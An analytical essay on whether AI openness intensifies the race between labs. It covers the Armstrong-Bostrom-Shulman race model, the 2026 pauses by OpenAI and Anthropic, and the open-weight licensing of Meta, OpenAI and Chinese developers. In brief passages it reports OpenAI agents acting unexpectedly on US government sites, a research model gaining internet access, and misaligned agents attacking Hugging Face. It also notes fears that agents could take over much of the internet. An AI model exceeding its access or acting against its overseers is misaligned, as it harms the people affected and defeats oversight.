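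A laboratory with a nine-month lead can pause for six months and still be three months ahead. One with a two-month lead will end up four months behind, and a less careful rival may have launched its own system by then. Shared algorithms and code shorten the lead and bring more laboratories close to the front. Bostrom expects a large enough group to include at least one that will go ahead without adequate safeguards. A large group will also find it harder to agree to wait. If each laboratory independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping such an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 59 per cent with five laboratories and 12 per cent with twenty.

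Other safety measures reduce performance, as in Bostrom's example of a system that runs a hundred times slower. Unlike a pause, this handicap lasts for as long as the developer accepts it. Bostrom thought a leading developer with time to spare could accept it until better methods made it unnecessary. If safe AI turned out to be permanently less efficient, the leader could use its advantage to get the rest of the world to agree never to launch the more dangerous kind.

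He did not think all openness had this drawback. If advanced AI is still far off, what laboratories publish today would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. Openness might even weaken the motive to race if each laboratory expected to share in the benefits of a rival's success.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

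A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

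This result follows from the second team's options. The leader's score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. To beat that, the second team must cut its safety level to just under 0.2, which gives it slightly less than a 0.2 chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so it gains nothing by racing. But if the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, which would be worth more to it than the 0.25 it could expect if the leader won.

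If shared code raises the second team's capability to 0.4, the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the same openness also halves enmity, to 0.25, the safety level returns to 0.4. In this version of the model, openness does no harm if it reduces enmity by at least the same proportion as it reduces the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, so we cannot tell from the model alone whether openness makes the race more dangerous. Bostrom also suggests that rivals could own shares in one another. Google, which runs a competing laboratory, already owns part of Anthropic.

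The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for capabilities that range from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
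| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. But in cases outside the table, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take extra risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks. If they also know everyone else's, a leader with a close rival does too. This result underlies Bostrom's warning that openness about capabilities, which helps governments prepare, might also worsen the race. American disclosure laws could have this effect if they revealed how close the competitors were, but they mostly concern dangers and safeguards, and companies already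 advertise their benchmark scores.

The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues point out that real teams would know one another's capabilities only roughly, differ in their enmity and adjust their choices over time. Their model also has a single race with a single winner, and no government that could step in. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, whereas some real safety work makes a product more useful, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. Real companies can also learn from a rival's accident before they have one of their own. The model is most useful for showing that a leading team that cares about safety may still cut precautions because of what the second team would do.

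### Meta's claims about the value of a lead

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that releasing a model gives little away. He expected AI to stay so competitive that any one model would have only a small advantage over the next best. Fortune (2025) gives the usual commercial objection that rivals can copy an open model, adapt it or turn its technology into a cheap commodity.

Two years later he valued a small advantage much more highly. In Meta's 2026 essay he writes that companies copy innovations within months, but customers always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He warns that any policy that delayed American releases by as little as a month could put the country's leadership at risk.

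The two claims are compatible for a company that is behind, but hard to reconcile for one that is ahead. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, several companies already had better models, so Meta had no lead to lose. But suppose a company has a closed model that rivals would need three months to match. If it publishes the weights, rivals can use and adapt an equally capable model at once, and the company loses a three-month lead, when even two months is very valuable. It would keep its training methods and computers, so it might still build the next model first. Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, as one would expect of a company that values a lead.

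Zuckerberg's hopes for the United States are similarly hard to reconcile. He supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories, but he also wants American open models to be the best in the world, and Chinese companies could download those the day they are released. He might answer that chips are harder to replace than models, and he does argue that distributing American systems widely is the best way to spread American values. On that argument, a lead is valuable partly because other people use the models, not only because the United States has them first.

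Zuckerberg also accepts more of Bostrom's argument than his conclusions suggest. He writes that American laboratories may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". This is Bostrom's reason for wanting the leader to have a comfortable margin. Zuckerberg also says that a laboratory will fall behind if it doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself. Keeping people in charge of the research is an example of a safety measure that reduces performance, because a laboratory that does so will progress more slowly than one that doesn't.

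Bostrom and Zuckerberg differ over the remedy. Bostrom would try to preserve the leader's margin. Zuckerberg would have Meta and similar companies build enough compute to keep up, because he considers a single dominant system more dangerous than haste. His main worry is also about delays to a model's release, whereas Bostrom wanted the developer to be able to stop making the system smarter. A company can test a finished model for months before selling it while its researchers use the model to build the next one. The company loses sales during that time but may keep its technical lead.

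President Trump reached a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump said that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China, and that he meant to keep it there. By Bostrom's reasoning, however, a large lead allows the leader to slow down.

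### How rivals responded to DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, together with a paper on how it had used trial and error to train the model to reason through problems. OpenAI had been selling a model with similar abilities for several months but had kept its methods private. DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's download chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

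Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January the company released o3-mini, which gave people without a subscription access to one of its reasoning models for the first time. In an essay that week, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one would expect from the general fall in the price of AI, and that companies would spend such savings on building more capable models. He also called for stronger export controls.

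Altman's announcement is direct evidence that an open release made a closed competitor hurry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety work. The company had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so that launch was roughly on schedule. Outsiders don't know which other releases it brought forward or what it gave up to do that.

R1 also put pressure on rivals in several ways. Its published method let other developers train their own reasoning models, which is the effect Bostrom had in mind. But the cheap app would have worried OpenAI even if DeepSeek had kept the weights and method secret.

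In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. As in the model, the company's level of safety now depends partly on what its rivals do. The clause applies whether the rival's system is open or closed.

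### A dropped promise and several pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise, made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still provided for a delay if the company believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Bostrom likewise thought that only a leader with time to spare could wait.

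Some companies nevertheless slowed down later that year. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model, and that it was pausing some of the work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason. The company wanted to secure its research computers and extend its monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

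Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted all the leading companies to slow down in a way outsiders could predict and verify, and serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

In a longer pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Condon reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. When training restarted, it no longer gave its frontier models live internet access. This is a small example of a safety measure that may reduce performance, because the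 models can no longer practise on the real web.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He says Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check.

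*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate suggesting that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The computer model of AI progress comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, and Lifland thinks the figure is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding improvements for the next run.

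Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up while AI research speeds up. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

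These events partly contradict a strong reading of Bostrom. OpenAI stopped its most important work for eleven days with close competitors behind it, so a tight race does not make pausing impossible. But every pause was much shorter than six months, and Anthropic's did not stop its research. This roughly fits the view that companies will pause only for as long as they can without falling behind. It would also fit if their safety problems needed only a few weeks' work, though neither company has said so.

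### Why the companies want to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the problem much as Bostrom did. It says "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace. The website carries supporting comments from several well-known researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had named chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory a year earlier.

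In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is close to Bostrom's assumption that some safety research has to wait for advanced systems. It also means that having time to pause is much more valuable now than when Bostrom wrote.

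Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because limits on speed require others to take part. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the call the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, had opposed slowing down two days earlier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later called for collective action among the laboratories and government measures to change their incentives.

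It is easy for companies to support a joint slowdown before anyone has to carry it out. Still, their statements are consistent with the model in one respect. A leader that would cut precautions because of a rival can take more of them if the same rule binds the rival.

China makes pausing harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the American lead is between six months and a year, it could be long enough for Bostrom's six-month pause, but not for a pause of several years.

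### Open rivals or closed ones?

The companies' statements show that competition makes them reluctant to slow down, but they don't show that openness tightens the competition, as Bostrom claimed. The two ideas are easy to confuse, especially since the strongest open models are Chinese. Amodei's worry about Chinese developers overtaking American ones would be much the same if the Chinese developers kept their models closed.

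By his figures, the nearest competitors of a leading American laboratory are other American laboratories, which are at most a few months behind, while Chinese models trail by 6 to 12 months. The measured gap to the best open models is similar on hard tasks but shorter on everyday ones. A laboratory that paused for three months, longer than any pause so far, would therefore probably be overtaken by a closed rival before an open one caught up.

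The closed laboratories no longer publish most of their code, so publishing it cannot explain why they are so close to one another. They have similar funding and chips, and, as Bostrom noted, researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Earlier openness probably did play a part. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. That supports Bostrom's view that shared ideas produce more competitors. It also fits his view that early openness does less harm, since others might well have found the idea before the race reached its final stage.

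The leading companies also put pressure on one another by trying to stay ahead, even if none of them shares its model weights. Amodei argues that Anthropic can improve the whole industry's safety practices by leading it, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place.

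Open developers may also be less able to exploit a pause than their position suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and less worth stealing. Suppose open developers are four months behind and make half their usual progress without new closed models to learn from. They would need eight months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so the leader could pause for six months and still be ahead. At full speed, they would catch up in four months, before the pause ended.

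But open weights make a pause harder to agree and enforce. A few closed laboratories can promise to slow down and let evaluators check, but nobody can make the same agreement with everyone who has downloaded a model, or withdraw the model if the agreement requires it. Few of those people have enough compute to train a frontier model, which limits the problem for now. It would become more serious if open models could do AI research on hardware that many organisations own.

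Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two sources of pressure.

| What to examine | What would point to open releases | What would point to closed rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates and safety testing | Companies hurry more after an open release than after an equally strong and cheap closed one | Companies hurry about equally after both |
| How new competitors reach the frontier | They build on published weights and methods | They rely on hiring and private research |
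| A joint slowdown by closed laboratories | Companies refuse to join, or soon resume, because of open models | Companies slow down once their closed rivals do |
| A long pause by the leader alone | Open developers keep their speed and catch up first | A closed laboratory takes the lead first |

There is little of this evidence so far. DeepSeek's R1 is one case for the first row, but there is no closed release of equal strength and price to compare it with. The leading laboratories have endorsed a joint slowdown but have not carried one out, and nobody has paused for long enough to test the last row. From what is known so far, closed rivals seem to be the more immediate reason a leading laboratory cannot stop for six months. Open releases seem to be a secondary reason that would matter more in a longer pause.

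The companies' own records would be the best source for the first row, since they contain each model's planned launch date and safety tests. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. If these evaluators and others like them at other companies can compare the plans with what happened after each rival's launch, they could find out whether an open release leads companies to cut more safety work than a closed one does.

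## Whether a company's openness can be relied on

People can keep the weights they have downloaded, but a model near the frontier today will be far behind it in a year or two. Open models therefore spread power only as long as someone keeps publishing new ones, and the companies that do so can stop whenever they like.

Bostrom's main objection to openness concerns the last stage of the race, so he considered a project that starts open, collects the near-term benefits and closes before the critical period. But he writes that a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the results. Such a project would therefore offer little reassurance to the many people who favour openness because they hope it will prevent a monopoly on advanced AI.

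### What could hold a developer to its word

Bostrom thought early openness might be hard to reverse if it became a norm among researchers, or if developers made commitments they could not easily back out of. This might apply to only part of the technology, leaving the algorithms open but the computing power in private hands.

Lock-in would keep the race close, but if the laboratories believed one another's promises to share, it might also make them less desperate to win.

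The norm of publishing research has weakened since Bostrom wrote. He named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as companies whose researchers regularly published their latest work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important.

Without a norm or a binding commitment, outsiders have to judge whether openness serves the company's own interests. It can if the company owns a complementary asset, which becomes more valuable because of what the company gives away, like the mines in Bostrom's earlier example. A software firm can likewise give away a program and sell technical support for it. Openness also helps with hiring, because able young researchers want to publish to show other employers what they can do, and they prefer companies that let them.

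These motives can keep a company open for years without any altruism. They also suggest that it will stop when openness no longer benefits the complementary asset, or when the company starts to sell what it used to give away.

In a note, Bostrom adds that if a developer can move from closed to open more easily than the other way, it loses something by starting open. A single model is clearly easier to open than to close, because its release is permanent. A company's policy is easier to change, because the company can decide again with each new model. OpenAI and Meta have each changed their policies in both directions.

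### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". They said it would share any patents with the world. In the certificate that created the organisation, the founders made a weaker legal promise, to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

Within a month, two of the founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had agreed in private that full openness would be temporary. Musk had sent his colleagues Scott Alexander's essay against OpenAI's plan, and Sutskever, who led the research, replied on 2 January 2016. He accepted that publishing everything could be dangerous in a hard takeoff, the sudden leap in AI's ability that Alexander feared. He wrote that as AI came closer, it would make sense to "start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant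 that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

This is very close to the plan that Bostrom thought could not reassure anyone. Outsiders could not take it into account, because OpenAI published the emails only in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its founding mission. But the email also shows that OpenAI's leaders had a safety reason for becoming less open years before they had anything to sell. OpenAI said publicly in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

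OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam, so it published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention.

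Money soon became a second reason for OpenAI to withhold its models. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In June 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper but kept the weights and sold access through a programming interface. It said that the income would pay for research, that most people could not run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off customers who misused the interface but could not recall a published model. That September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Safety hardly explains the exclusivity, even if it may explain why OpenAI withheld the weights.

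OpenAI stopped sharing the science as well when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It left the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and computing power used out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years, because it made no sense to give away something that would one day be extremely powerful.

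OpenAI never stopped sharing its models entirely. In 2022 it published Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. But it released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and August 2025. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had embarrassed the American companies, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different approach to open source. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that changing the approach was not the company's highest priority.

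OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests, then published them on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. OpenAI said the models would suit customers who wanted to run AI on their own machines, and Altman hoped the world would build on American technology. Two days later the company launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed.

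From 2020 to 2023, safety and commercial interest favoured the same decisions, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. GPT-2 is the best evidence that the concern about safety was sincere, because OpenAI had no product to protect at the time and published the full model once its fears had eased. The return to open weights is better evidence of the effect of competition. OpenAI did test gpt-oss thoroughly, but since 2023 Chinese companies had started giving away strong models, and nothing had happened to make open weights safer in general.

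### Meta from Llama to Muse

In February 2023, Meta released its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial work. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. That July, Meta made Llama 2 available to businesses, and for the next two years it routinely published its best language models. Meta has changed its licences several times.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
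|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Meta's own | Services with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Nobody may use the model to improve other language models. |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Meta's own | The limit on very large services remains. People may use the model to improve others, but those models' names must begin with "Llama". |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Users must keep the copyright and licence notices. |
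| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta's own | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement. Products must carry a label. Military and critical infrastructure uses are off limits. |

Zuckerberg was frank about his commercial motives in the 2024 letter. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*, identifies Meta's experience with Apple as a central motive. Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers had adopted them as a standard. If enough developers built on Llama, their tools and improvements would make Llama cheaper and better for Meta too. In Bostrom's terms, Meta's complementary assets were its apps and the advertising it sells in them.

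In July 2025, Zuckerberg called for care over open-sourcing, citing the new safety concerns that superintelligence would raise. He had expressed a similar reservation before, although many readers took the 2025 statement as a retreat. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, recalls that he had said on a 2024 podcast that it might not be safe to publish a model after a significant change in capabilities. The July 2024 letter, published a few months after the podcast, gave readers little warning of that possibility.

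Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, on 8 April 2026 but kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* describes this as a move away from the open-weights strategy. Danger alone does not explain the decision well, since Meta published a newer version of the same model six months later, after giving it more safety training. Meta had also fallen behind its competitors and was spending enormous sums to catch up.

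Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, the small laptop model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for people who want to keep their data on their own machines. On the same day, according to Axios, Meta promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change to Meta noticing that running AI had become expensive and that businesses wanted control over the models they used.

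Meta kept its promise after more than nine weeks, when it released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. By then it had launched two newer models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the beginning of September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. On 12 October Meta launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes as built to run personal and professional agents. According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

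In July 2024 anyone could download Meta's best model on the day it launched, but in October 2026 the model they could download was one Meta had already replaced twice. The older model is still valuable because it is capable and people can keep its weights permanently. But this policy differs from the one Zuckerberg defended in 2024, and it is less useful to people who worry that a few companies will have the strongest systems to themselves.

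### The terms of Muse Spark Open

Meta says the licence's "limited commercial terms" will let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, explains that nobody has to pay to adapt the model or include it in their own software. But a company that sells access to it as an online service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.

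*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives a higher threshold of $20 million a month, counted across the whole business. Whichever account is right, the main targets are the hosting companies that let customers switch away from Meta. Lambert writes that other prominent developers of open models set similar limits to collect a share of what these hosts earn.

Lambert also objects that the terms cover the model's outputs and any models people derive from it. A company that trains its own model on text from Muse Spark Open therefore cannot be sure what it may do with the result. He expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, and he notes that almost nobody obeys the rule about labels. So far, licences have not determined which models people adopt.

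Unenforced terms still matter to anyone who needs to plan. A student can ignore them, but a bank's lawyers will ask what happens if Meta changes its mind. The Apache licence that covers Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, so a user who keeps to its few conditions won't lose it. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets the company end the agreement if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Meta could not erase the copies itself, but it could sue a business that kept using one.

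### Has Meta begun to sell what it gave away?

Nolan quotes Zuckerberg's assurance in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". That assurance depended on Meta not selling access to its models, but Meta has since begun to sell access.

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model Meta offered through its new Model API, a paid programming interface, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Meta also wants people to subscribe to its Muse agent. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) presents Muse Wonder as part of a push for income outside advertising. Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

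Meta also has far more money to recover than it did in 2024. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an interview with Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalls deciding to spend around $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models.

Income from selling access to a model affects a company's decision to publish the weights. Suppose the company earns *R* a year from these sales and would lose a share *s* of that income to other hosts if it published. If publishing is worth *B* a year in recruits, outside improvements and political goodwill, the company gains by publishing when *B* is greater than *sR*.

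In 2024 Meta's *R* was close to zero, so almost any benefit was enough to justify publishing. If a new model instead earned $2 billion a year, and 40 per cent of that would move to other hosts, publishing would have to be worth more than $800 million. Once a better model had replaced it and its sales had fallen to $200 million, that threshold would drop to $80 million. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out customers who would choose a good free model over its successor. But it accounts for the main features of Meta's new policy. The company publishes models after it has replaced them, which lowers *R*, and it makes large hosts negotiate, which lowers *s*.

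One part of Meta's old advantage remains. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that advertising can pay for developing and running Meta's models, whereas some rivals depend on subscriptions and API fees. Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 at a fraction of the price of comparable models, and Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories for "very high margins". Free weights also put pressure on those margins. So Meta still has a reason to publish models that compete with its rivals' products, as long as they do not compete too strongly with its own best model.

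Selling access through an interface also benefits Meta by bringing in data, which it doesn't get from copies that people run on their own computers. According to Vercel, a cloud company that offers the service, customers pay much less for Muse Spark 1.2 if they let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers.

Zuckerberg's premise in the 2024 letter was stronger than he needed. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to models whose weights anyone can download. Many customers pay them anyway, because running a very large model is difficult and the developer often does it well. Selling access makes openness more expensive for Meta but does not rule it out.

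### Developers in China and elsewhere

Several Chinese companies have a better record than Meta. DeepSeek has published its leading language models since its early releases. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company would not close its models. He argued that in a fast-moving field secrecy gives only temporary protection, and that openness earns a company respect and helps it attract talent.

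Other companies have opened only some of their models. Alibaba published dozens of Qwen models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it can profit both by renting out computers to run the open models and by selling access to the closed ones. Riley lists a newer model, Qwen3.8, among the strong Chinese open models of autumn 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has published some smaller models and kept its flagship closed.

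Moonshot and Baidu moved towards openness. Moonshot released its first well-known reasoning model as a closed model in January 2025, but that July it published Kimi K2 under a licence with the condition that very large commercial users display the model's name. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. He changed course after DeepSeek's success, and Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

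Chinese companies probably have stronger reasons than American ones to publish their models' weights. Many foreign customers do not want to send their data to a server in China, and open weights let them run the models elsewhere. Export controls also leave Chinese developers with fewer chips to serve customers themselves, so it helps them if other companies host their models. These reasons could weaken if Chinese developers gained enough chips and foreign customers to sell access on a large scale. They would then be tempted, as Meta was, to keep their models closed.

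Outsiders may not notice such a change at once. In mid-October 2026 Lambert asked where Moonshot and Z.ai had been since they launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 111 days after Kimi K3's launch, so it had not given up on open weights. Until then, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had changed its policy or was just taking longer to finish its next model.

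Western developers have wavered more. Mistral made its name in 2023 with a model under the Apache licence. In February 2024, in partnership with Microsoft, it released its first large model but sold access only through an interface. It returned to the Apache licence with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Lambert reported that when Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it did not release the weights immediately. Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2 about a year after launching the model, when it was already selling a much better one.

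In most of these decisions, companies that wanted to catch up or win attention tended to publish, while those with a strong product to sell tended to wait. The exceptions, such as OpenAI's full release of GPT-2, mostly date from before large language models earned much money. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their best work, but neither has held the overall lead, so nobody knows whether they would publish a model that was clearly ahead of every competitor's.

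### Can the argument be right if Meta is unreliable?

An argument can be right even if the person making it fails to live up to it. If Zuckerberg is right that concentrated AI is dangerous, Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed may add slightly to the danger, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Researchers can study Muse Spark Open whatever Meta's motives for publishing it. Similarly, OpenAI's safety reasons for secrecy may have been correct even though they also suited its business.

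This defence works better for claims about what happens once weights are public than for claims about what companies will do. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that openness was in Meta's own interest and would remain so, to assure developers that they could safely build on Llama. Meta's later conduct is direct evidence about that claim. His 2026 essay relies even more on the company's future behaviour, because he expects Meta to offer everyone a capable agent and enough compute to use it. Accepting the whole case for a balance of power still leaves open whether Meta will go on supplying its share.

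Openness can prevent a monopoly only if someone publishes strong models when it is expensive to do so. If even Meta, the best-known advocate of openness, withholds its strongest model once that model is good enough to sell, then voluntary openness probably comes mainly from companies that are behind. These companies can limit how long a leader goes unmatched, as several Chinese companies have done, but the leader is unlikely to share its own models.

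Some of this caution is also reasonable. Zuckerberg always reserved the right to keep a dangerous model private, and few people would want a company to publish weights that could help someone start an epidemic. But Meta judges for itself when a model is too dangerous. Even if its reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed were sincere, they do not help the public predict what it will do next.

### Making openness harder to reverse

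With a good licence, what a company has already published stays open. In August 2023 the software company HashiCorp put new versions of Terraform, a popular program for managing cloud computers, under a more restrictive licence. Other developers took the last open version, renamed it OpenTofu and continued developing it without HashiCorp. The possibility of such a split gives any owner a reason to hesitate before closing an open program.

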